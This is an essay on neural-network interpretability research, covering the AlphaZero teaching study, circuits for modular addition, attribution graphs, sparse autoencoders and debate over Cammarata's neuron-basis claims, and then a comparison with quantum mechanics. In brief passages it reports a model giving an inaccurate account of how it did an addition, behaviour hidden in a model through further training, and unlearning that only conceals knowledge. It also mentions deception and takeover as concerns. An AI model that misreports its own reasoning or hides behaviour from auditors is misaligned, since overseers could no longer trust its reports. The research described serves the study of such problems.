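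*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. Schut and her colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. To find one, they compared positions from the line of play AlphaZero selects with positions from a line it rates as inferior, and computed a direction along which the positions from the selected line score higher.

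Most directions found in this way would be useless for teaching, because players would already know the idea or couldn't understand it. So the researchers kept only concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's own games than of games between people. They also gave example positions for each concept to a weaker version of the network, and dropped the concept if the network didn't learn to choose the right moves.

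Four leading grandmasters then attempted chess puzzles based on the concepts, without any help. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, and finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four solved a larger share of the puzzles after the lesson than before it, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the purpose of AlphaZero's moves.

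Schwartz wrote as though we might never understand any of what a machine knew and we didn't. This result is modest evidence against so general a claim. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice. The filters also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, and it left out the concepts Schwartz would have been interested in.

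The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves and had to work out for themselves what the moves had in common. Nobody told them how AlphaZero computes anything, so they learned something about chess but very little about how the machine works. That may be all a chess player needs. 72news.ru reports that Kim sees no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles in science, and doubts that scientists would be content to solve problems with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues.

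## What researchers have learned by taking networks apart

Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to know how a network arrives at its answers, which the grandmasters' lesson left out. They have worked this out almost completely for a few very small networks, but they still disagree about what the parts of large networks are.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 70 + 60, the sum is 130 and the remainder is 17. Training used only about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first the network memorised those and got nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it began to answer the others correctly, and it soon got nearly all of them right.

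Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles on circles. On one circle, each number is 14/113 of a full turn past the one before. Not counting whole turns, 70 is at about 242 degrees and 60 is at about 156. These angles add up to 398 degrees, which is the same direction as 38 degrees, the angle for 17.

The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

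cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 70 and 60 this gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405), or about 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The sine is computed similarly. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998 because eight steps on this circle are almost exactly one full turn. The network separates the two answers by using five circles, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 only about 1.4.

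Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. The network could no longer add when they removed the five circles, but it did slightly better than before when they kept the circles and removed nearly everything else. They also explained why the network had improved suddenly during training. The circles had been growing for some time while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, and a penalty on large weights eventually removed those answers.

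This is close to how well engineers understand a calculator. But Nanda and colleagues chose a task whose mathematics people worked out centuries ago, and they recognised the pattern because they knew trigonometry. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation that researchers could use to recognise patterns in Llama.

### The same answers by another route

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues soon found that similar networks can learn a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), they called the method described above the clock and the new one the pizza. In the pizza method, the network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 70 and 60, that point lies in the direction of 199 degrees, half of 398, and the network can work out the answer from there.

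The pizza method is less reliable when two numbers lie almost opposite each other on a circle, because the point halfway between them is close to the centre and its direction is a poor guide to the sum. On any one circle, a pizza network therefore gives a weaker signal for some sums than for others, whereas a clock network's signal is equally strong for all of them. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the two methods apart. Fairly small differences in architecture changed which method a network learned, and some networks used several methods at once.

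Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. On this view, whether the networks learned one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is. Programmers face the same choice when deciding whether two slightly different sorting routines are both insertion sort.

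Maxime Méloux and colleagues suggested in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that a single network may fit several incompatible explanations. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, using networks tiny enough that they could test every candidate explanation of a given form. They tried finding a circuit and then working out what its neurons compute, and they also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. Both approaches produced many explanations that passed the usual tests. Dozens of circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a typical circuit could be read as any of hundreds of combinations of logic gates.

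Ordinary software has a version of this problem. A programmer can write XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and someone who had only the compiled binary might not be able to tell which was used. The programmer knows, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about a trained network.

XOR is an extreme case, though, because it has only four possible inputs. A neuron that is either on or off can therefore respond to them in only sixteen ways, so many explanations are bound to coincide. A larger task gives researchers far more chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also question whether people need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network.

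### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers at Anthropic attempted something similar on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, made of millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Then, for a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the next word.

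When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. They replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the total and another to work out that the last digit was 5. When asked how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

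The graphs also showed planning. When the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were already active, and it later used "rabbit" as the rhyme. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on this research, said in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that models often determine what they will write several words ahead, which surprises people who have heard that models predict one word at a time. He described the method as poking and prodding. Researchers turn off a part of the model and see whether the model stops doing what they think that part does.

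The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even these graphs describe the substitute, so they leave out whatever it failed to capture. They also don't explain why the model's attention went to some earlier words and not others. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

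This is much less than understanding a quarter of the model, because each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. The researchers had to run many more experiments before they could say anything general about how Claude looks up capitals or adds numbers. Someone debugging ordinary software also follows one run at a time, but can usually read the code to see what would have happened in another run.

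### Dictionaries that disagree

The attribution graphs depend on features from a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder. If such features are the model's real parts, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find roughly the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

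The model may have far more than 131,000 features, with each autoencoder finding a different selection, much as two short dictionaries of English include different rare words. That could partly explain why the autoencoders differ, but the features have also turned out to be less precise than researchers thought. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might become active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

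Researchers have found interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't destroy it, so an autoencoder can still recover the fact that a sentence contains the word "Monday". Such a feature is real, but it comes from the text and reveals nothing about what training did. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but the usual overall scores don't distinguish them from the rest. Jonas and Kording's analysis of the games chip similarly produced plausible findings that meant very little.

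The dictionaries leave things out as well. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built one with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere, treats how to divide a network into parts as a still unsolved problem.

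### Networks trained to be readable

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and another group of colleagues changed the network instead of the tool used to study it. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest networks, so each neuron could affect only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

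One of these tasks was to close a list with the right number of brackets. The researchers found that the network marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign that the text is inside a nested list. A programmer who read this in someone else's code would see the bug at once, because padding the text lowers the average. When the researchers padded the text, the network made the mistake they expected. Correctly predicting a failure they hadn't yet seen is stronger evidence of understanding than a convincing diagram.

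Such networks need far more computing power than equally capable ordinary ones, so nobody is going to build a leading chatbot this way soon. But the experiment suggests that some of the mess in ordinary networks comes from how people train them.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind drew a different lesson from the difficulties with autoencoders. In March 2025 it reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. To make a linear probe, which is about the simplest tool in the field, researchers record a model's activations on texts with and without some property, then find a direction that separates the two groups. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that year that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda had given up hoping for full reverse engineering,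 but thought that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help people get by.

His team made this its policy in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would start from problems in AI safety, use the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on practical tasks. Critics such as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already called the mechanistic approach misguided. The team's decision is evidence that experienced researchers expected complete explanations to take too long to be useful. It is weaker evidence that no such explanations exist, because a team with limited time could reasonably make the same choice even if they did.

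### The cat, the car and the letter V

Less than a year later, Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons, the obvious parts of a network to study. He had helped to produce the evidence against studying neurons in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). He and his colleagues were surprised by how approachable the image network InceptionV1 was. They could see it assemble a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons made no sense to them, and the most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

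The usual explanation was network superposition. On this account, a network with too few neurons stores unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely interfere with each other. Cats could have shared a neuron with teapots almost equally well, so researchers can't infer a neuron's other meanings from one of them. They would have to separate the meanings with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder before they could study the network.

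In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata describes looking again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron and asking what single thing it might be detecting. He saw almost at once that it was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the nose of a bullet train activates the neuron too, and that round shapes inhibit it. It also says that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share.

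The pool table is good evidence for his reading, because if the network had combined cats and cars at random, there would be no reason to expect a pool table to activate the same neuron. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this general type, which detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

He also withdrew the one circuit that he and Olah had published as an example of superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as though the network were storing the feature there for later layers to recover. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit that fits the description.

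Cammarata next retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer techniques that help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. He then trained the network in sizes that varied by a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in the smallest version stood for broader categories, with one neuron for cars where a bigger version had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is not what we would expect if networks mixed unrelated things when they ran short of neurons, because the smallest version should then have mixed the most.

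This is his strongest argument about image networks, because it tests a prediction on which the two theories differ. Other laboratories can repeat the test, but until they do, the result rests on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. It also doesn't show that superposition never happens, since researchers can produce it on purpose in very small artificial networks, whose features settle into directions at regular angles to one another.

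### How neurons branch

Some neurons in language models respond to stranger combinations than cats and cars. Researchers at Anthropic described one in 2023 that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Cammarata thinks that most such cases come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

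He also describes a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of things, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them. The Bengali followed the same pattern.

Dean Ball invents a similar case in Hyperdimensional. His imaginary neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until one learns that they all come from Italy. The example makes Cammarata's idea easy to grasp, but it also shows how the idea could mislead, because a clever person can find something in common among almost any five things. To show that the neuron really detects Italian products, Ball would have to check that it responds to Italian things he hadn't thought of and doesn't respond to shotguns from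 elsewhere. The V shape has passed a check of this sort. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" is harder to test, because the theory allows a neuron to branch in many directions and doesn't predict which. Watching the neuron grow during training, as Cammarata has begun to do, is probably the best test available.

Cammarata hopes that networks will get easier to understand as researchers understand more of them. The newsletter *thezvi*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him comparing the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which every piece already in place limits where the others can go. He therefore thinks that explaining a whole network might be easier than explaining only the parts people worry about, such as deception, which may consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. He also suggests that studying neurons and circuits directly might be most of what interpretability needs,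 but he calls this highly speculative.

### What the 90 per cent counts

Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attracted the most attention. From what he calls preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the model's neuron poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

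A pole is one end of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. Neurons in older models, such as GPT-2 XL, are either active or close to zero. In newer models like Qwen, each neuron multiplies two numbers it computes from its inputs. One acts as a gate that is usually almost closed. The other can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open, the neuron can either add a fixed pattern to the model's running calculation or subtract it. Cammarata counts the positive and negative poles separately.

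Cammarata doesn't define "one main job" exactly. A pole has one if its activations centre on a single recognisable thing, even if it also has small responses to related things. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool credited this neuron with several unrelated jobs. Closer inspection showed that the neuron had often detected that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on how many weak activations are included and on what one regards as a single thing. He gave a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

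News reports contrasted the 90 per cent with 1.7 per cent, the share of neurons that he and his colleagues at OpenAI had interpreted in 2023. That project used a different model and a far stricter test. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron, then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. A neuron passed if the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in its activations.

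| | Model | What was counted | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A written description predicts the activations fairly well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons chosen at random | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |

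The Titanic neuron could easily fail the first test and pass the third. Given the description "mentions of the Titanic", GPT-4 would wrongly predict no activation for a passage about steam engines. Counting poles also improves the result, because a neuron with one meaning at each end counts as two successes instead of one neuron with two meanings.

Hindustan Times reports the figure in the middle row, which is the most informative of the three. GPT-2 XL's weights haven't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come entirely from better tools and a looser standard. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributed. Chance alone would move a result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way, so the sample size is not the problem.

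### "Fine" or historic

The most enthusiastic responses came from people who don't work on interpretability. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". He also quotes Ball, whom he lists as working at OpenAI too. In the same collection, Evžen Wybitul says that people at OpenAI outside interpretability were treating the essay almost as a religious event, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were saying it was fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

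Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

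The objection is serious. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form about 1.3 trillion pairs. Someone who knows what each neuron mainly does still doesn't know what a particular pair does together, let alone a group of fifty. If the audit's sample is representative, nobody understands 2 to 4 per cent of the model's poles, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000.

Yudkowsky replied with a parable, which IBTimes UK took as a refusal to accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz thought the essay had made him slightly less pessimistic about AI. Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist who had defended interpretability research against sceptics a year earlier, considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less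 than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know what nearly every variable in a tax program stands for without knowing how the program calculates tax. ARC wants explanations that account for a model's performance, and a list of neurons with their main functions accounts for very little of it. The critics are right that the essay leaves most of this work undone. But the list would still be valuable, because a program is far easier to reverse engineer when you know what 90 per cent of its variables mean.

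### The companion paper and the neuron for "John"

Cammarata had promised a technical paper with fuller evidence, and it came out on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that people can use those descriptions to predict when they will fire. The last claim matters most because neurons had failed a similar test in 2023.

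Sparse here means that a neuron makes little difference most of the time. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) highlights the main result in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In a model that sends each word through only some of its weights, the researchers set the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. This partly answers the complaint that Cammarata ignores weak activations, since most of them seem to do little. But the increase in loss isn't negligible, because under a scaling law OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a tenfold increase in computing power lowers loss by only about 11 per cent.

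As testingthewaters points out, people took up interpretability largely to predict what models would do in untested situations. An average over ordinary text is a poor guide to those situations. Tigges and colleagues themselves describe a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to tornadoes. A researcher with a smaller collection of text might have found only the response to Colorado and thought the description complete.

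Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached partly similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to a model's output, and tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

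One of their examples shows how much a neuron's number of meanings depends on whether people look at its inputs or its outputs. A neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B becomes active for questions about a password-cracking program and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is highly polysemantic. But the program is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based on its inputs didn't mention John. So Nanda could call this neuron polysemantic and Cammarata could say it has one function, even if they agreed about everything it does.

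In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons for practical tasks. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor discover behaviour that someone had hidden in a model through further training. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared only to hide that knowledge.

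### If neurons are like variables

Network superposition was one of the better reasons to think that neural networks differ from ordinary software in kind, because nobody can read overlapping features as exactly as a programmer reads settings packed into a byte. But if Cammarata is right about neurons, a neuron resembles a variable whose name has been lost. Understanding a network would then be much like reverse engineering an enormous binary, and networks would differ from ordinary software only in degree.

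Even if he is right about neurons, superposition could still matter elsewhere. Qwen3-32B passes information from layer to layer as a list of 5,120 numbers, and all 1.6 million neurons write into that list. A space with 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles, so many of the neurons' outputs must overlap. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the overlap less of a problem but doesn't remove it. Gao's weight-sparse transformers also weaken the argument for a difference in kind. They are neural networks too, and people can read their circuits much more easily, so training doesn't have to produce unreadable circuits. For now, though, avoiding them takes so much computing power that the practical difficulty remains.

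Labelling the parts of a network is also not enough to explain what it does, even when the network is small enough to understand completely. Most neurons in the network that adds modulo 113 follow just one of its five circles, so someone could label nearly all of them correctly. They would then have a list of waves at five frequencies, but would still need to recognise the trigonometric identity to see that the network was adding.

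## Quantum mechanics as a theory that works without being understood

Someone who had labelled the neurons of the adding network would know its parts but not its formula. Physicists have nearly the opposite problem with quantum mechanics. They have the formula and can calculate with it, but after a century they still disagree about what it describes. People sometimes cite this disagreement in arguments about neural networks. Some conclude that science can manage without understanding, others that understanding has limits nobody can pass, and others that a mystery tends to clear up once people find better concepts. These conclusions depend on what physicists lack, which a small experiment with light can show.

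### One photon and two half-silvered mirrors

A half-silvered mirror lets half of the light through and reflects the rest. When a physicist sends in a single photon, the smallest amount of light a detector can register, it always turns up whole, about half the time on each side of the mirror.

Now suppose she uses ordinary mirrors to bring the two paths together at another half-silvered mirror, with detectors A and B behind it. B registers all of the photons and A none. If each half-silvered mirror sent photons one way or the other at random, each detector would register half of them.

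Quantum mechanics predicts this with a little arithmetic. The state of the photon is a list of numbers called amplitudes, one for each place where a detector might find it. Passing through a half-silvered mirror multiplies an amplitude by 1/√2, and being reflected multiplies it by i/√2, where i is the square root of −1. Two routes lead to each detector, and their amplitudes add up:

A: (1/√2)(1/√2) + (i/√2)(i/√2) = ½ − ½ = 0

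B: (1/√2)(i/√2) + (i/√2)(1/√2) = i/2 + i/2 = i

Under the Born rule, which Max Born proposed in 1926, the probability of a result is the square of the amplitude's size. This gives 0 for A and 1 for B. If the physicist blocks one path, only one route to each detector remains, each with an amplitude of size ½. The obstacle then absorbs half the photons, a quarter reach B, and a quarter reach A, which none reached when both paths were open.

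Physicists agree on these numbers but disagree about measurement. Until a detector clicks, the Schrödinger equation determines how the amplitudes change, with no element of chance. When it clicks, physicists apply the Born rule and replace the old state with one that matches the result. But a detector is made of atoms, which ought to obey the Schrödinger equation too, and the theory doesn't define what makes an interaction a measurement. Physicists in the Copenhagen tradition treat the state as a means of predicting results. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation think every result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Others add definite properties that the state leaves out, although Bell's theorem restricts what these properties could be. When Nature surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, the Copenhagen view was the most popular, with only 36 per cent.

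### Feynman's remark and Mermin's slogan

Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for the quantum theory of electrons and light, said in a 1964 public lecture at Cornell, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." The lecture was published the next year in *The Character of Physical Law*. He contrasted quantum mechanics with relativity, which newspapers had once said only twelve people understood, but which many people understood after reading Einstein's paper. He advised his audience not to feel that they had to understand the rest of the lecture "in terms of some model", and warned them against asking how nature could be like that.

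Feynman meant specifically that nobody can picture the photon as a familiar object, such as a ball or a water wave, and get the right results. He then spent the rest of the lecture explaining how electrons behave when they pass through two holes, which he could hardly have done without some understanding of the theory.

Physicists now use the remark as a standard joke to open a course. Pasayten Institute's *Who Understands Quantum Mechanics* objects to this habit but admires how one lecturer, Ramamurti Shankar, uses the joke to welcome students to a hard subject. *Nobody understands quantum physics?*, a discussion on Physics Forums, concludes more carefully that physicists don't understand quantum mechanics in the way they understand the mechanics of planets and billiard balls, because it doesn't give every quantity a value when nobody measures it. They still regard it as the most rigorously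 tested theory they have, and for most practical work they need only the rules for predicting results.

People also quote the phrase "Shut up and calculate", often as Feynman's. The physicist David Mermin wrote it in a 1989 column for Physics Today as his one-sentence summary of the Copenhagen interpretation. He immediately added that he wouldn't shut up, because he thought there was still something to learn from the strangeness of quantum mechanics. Fifteen years later he looked for the source of the phrase, which he too had seen credited to Feynman, and found his own column.

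### Who has made the comparison

Explicit comparisons between neural networks and quantum mechanics are rare, and most come from blogs and readers' comments. Physicists who write about opaque AI often don't make the comparison. Schwartz, a Harvard particle physicist who thinks people should give up hope of understanding what machines learn, draws on astronomy, geology and animal minds, but not on quantum mechanics.

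*Prediction and understanding cannot both be maximized in complex systems*, an unsigned web essay, uses the comparison to argue that understanding is impossible. The essay starts from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which says that a particle's position and momentum cannot both have sharp values. It proposes that accurate prediction and real understanding exclude each other in the same way, because the details needed for prediction won't fit into a simple theory. But Heisenberg's principle is an inequality that physicists derive from the theory, with a known constant in it:

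Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here Δx and Δp are the spreads in position and momentum, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For an electron confined to the width of an atom, the relation means that the speed must be uncertain by at least about 580 kilometres a second. Understanding has no comparable unit, and no known constant links it to prediction. The essay's underlying argument is that some systems have no description much shorter than themselves, as Lillicrap and Kording claimed about Go, and the uncertainty principle adds nothing to that argument.

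*A Parable of Explainability* comes closest to saying that understanding is unnecessary, at least for the person who asks. In its example, someone asks a physicist to explain the evidence for the Higgs boson. The short answer conveys only that the physicist is very sure and thinks the result is wonderful. To follow the full answer, the listener would have to learn quantum mechanics, the standard model of particle physics and the statistics behind the experiments. Most people accept that the Higgs boson exists without learning any of this, but they rely on physicists who have. No specialists can yet give the full answer about a large language model.

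In *Does machine learning justify changing our need for a glass box?*, Awad, a blogger with a background in physics and engineering, uses quantum mechanics as an example of a theory people *do* understand. Awad calls the Schrödinger equation a glass box, because every valid step in working with it leads to another statement about the same physical situation. A neural network, by contrast, is a black box that people can only test. Awad's view of quantum mechanics conflicts with Feynman's remark less than it seems to, because Feynman was talking about how the world could be as the equation describes it, while Awad was talking about how an answer follows from the equation.

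A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, compared neural networks with quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the particles inside atomic nuclei. The theory describes quite accurately how these particles interact, but a large supercomputer can simulate only a few hundred of them, and nothing at that scale gives any sign of the variety of the visible world. The reader wanted to encourage humility about how much remains unknown. This theory is hard to apply, which is a different problem from the one Feynman complained about.

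### If physicists can do without understanding

None of these writers sets out step by step why quantum mechanics would show that people can do without understanding neural networks. A reconstruction might go like this:

1. Nobody understands quantum mechanics.
2. People rely on it anyway, in transistors, lasers and hospital scanners, and are right to.
3. Neural networks also work although nobody understands them.
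4. So people can be right to rely on neural networks without understanding them.

The opening premise is true only in Feynman's sense. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, quantum mechanics is intelligible to physicists who can tell without exact calculation what a change to an experiment will do, but physicists lack an agreed account of what the quantum state is. The historian of physics David Kaiser, quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, finds it paradoxical that physicists haven't always welcomed questions about what quantum theory means, even though everyone agrees it is a crowning achievement. People who study a neural network have a different problem. They agree that a weight is a number in a file, but they lack a theory of what the network will do.

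The premise about reliance is true, and the electron's magnetic moment is the best evidence for it. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and in 1928 Paul Dirac's equation for the electron implied a strength of exactly 1 in the natural unit. The full quantum theory of electrons and light adds small corrections:

1 + α/2π − 0.3285(α/π)² + 1.1812(α/π)³ − …

The number α, about 1/137, measures the strength of the electric force. Julian Schwinger found the correction α/2π in 1948. Later corrections get much smaller and harder to calculate, and the most recent required more than 12,000 diagrams.

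| How the value was obtained | Electron's magnetic moment |
|---|---|
| One correction | 1.00116141 |
| Two corrections | 1.00115964 |
| Three corrections | 1.00115965223 |
| Full calculation, with α measured using rubidium atoms | 1.00115965218025 |
| Full calculation, with α measured using caesium atoms | 1.00115965218161 |
| Measured by Fan, Gabrielse and colleagues (2023) | 1.00115965218059 |

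Theory and experiment agree to twelve digits on the strength of the electron's magnetism. The calculation uses a value of α, the fine-structure constant, that comes from experiments on how atoms recoil when they absorb light, so it isn't a summary of earlier measurements of the electron's magnetism. A more precise comparison isn't possible until physicists find out why rubidium and caesium atoms give slightly different values of α. The same theory, with the same α, also predicts the colours of light that hydrogen gives off.

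This is why the comparison fails at the third premise. No short theory lets anyone work out in advance that Llama will put 9.11 above 9.9. The only calculation that gives Llama's answer with comparable exactness is the one Llama performs. Someone can do that calculation on another computer before the model goes on sale, which counts as a prediction, but only for the request they tried, much like measuring one electron without being able to predict what the next will do. Physicists who follow Mermin's slogan, "shut up and calculate", have quantum theory to calculate with, whereas someone who applies the slogan to a language model can only run the model.

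Researchers have some general laws about networks. Shortly after OpenAI started training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But a loss is an average over a lot of text. Wolfram writes in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that it is far from clear which parts of the usual set-up are essential and which are just details. Physicists settled that question for quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

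The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. People can check a network's answers, and for some uses that may be enough. For *AI's black box problem* (2026), Malone interviewed physicists about the networks they use. David Sutherland of the University of Glasgow told her he ranks reproducibility above interpretability. She reports that, without machine learning, physicists would have needed 15 to 125 per cent more data to measure Higgs boson decays with the same sensitivity. They seem to have benefited a lot from programs they couldn't fully explain, with little loss.

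Particle physicists can accept this partly because they understand so much else. They train many of their networks on collisions simulated using quantum theory, so they know the right answer for every example and can measure how often the network is wrong. Awad describes a similar case, in which researchers trained a network to predict the lowest energy an electron can have in a randomly shaped trap. Half of its errors were below about 0.04 electronvolts. To measure those errors, the researchers had to solve the Schrödinger equation for the same traps. An insurer that uses a language model to summarise medical records cannot calculate the correct summaries from an equation.

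A formula can also reveal its own faults in places where nobody has looked. Awad's example is the old law for the light given off by a hot object, which physicists derived before quantum theory. For an object at temperature T it gives the energy at wavelength λ as

u = 8πkT/λ⁴

where k is a constant. The law works well at long wavelengths. But anyone who lets λ shrink towards zero can see that the energy grows without limit, so the law must fail somewhere. A network fitted to measurements at long wavelengths would also give an answer for short ones, probably a finite and quite believable one, and nothing in it would warn the user.

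### Dirac and the laws of chemistry

In 1929 Dirac wrote in *Quantum Mechanics of Many-Electron Systems* that physicists completely knew the laws behind much of physics and "the whole of chemistry", but that applying them exactly led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". This difficulty is unrelated to the question of what measurement is.

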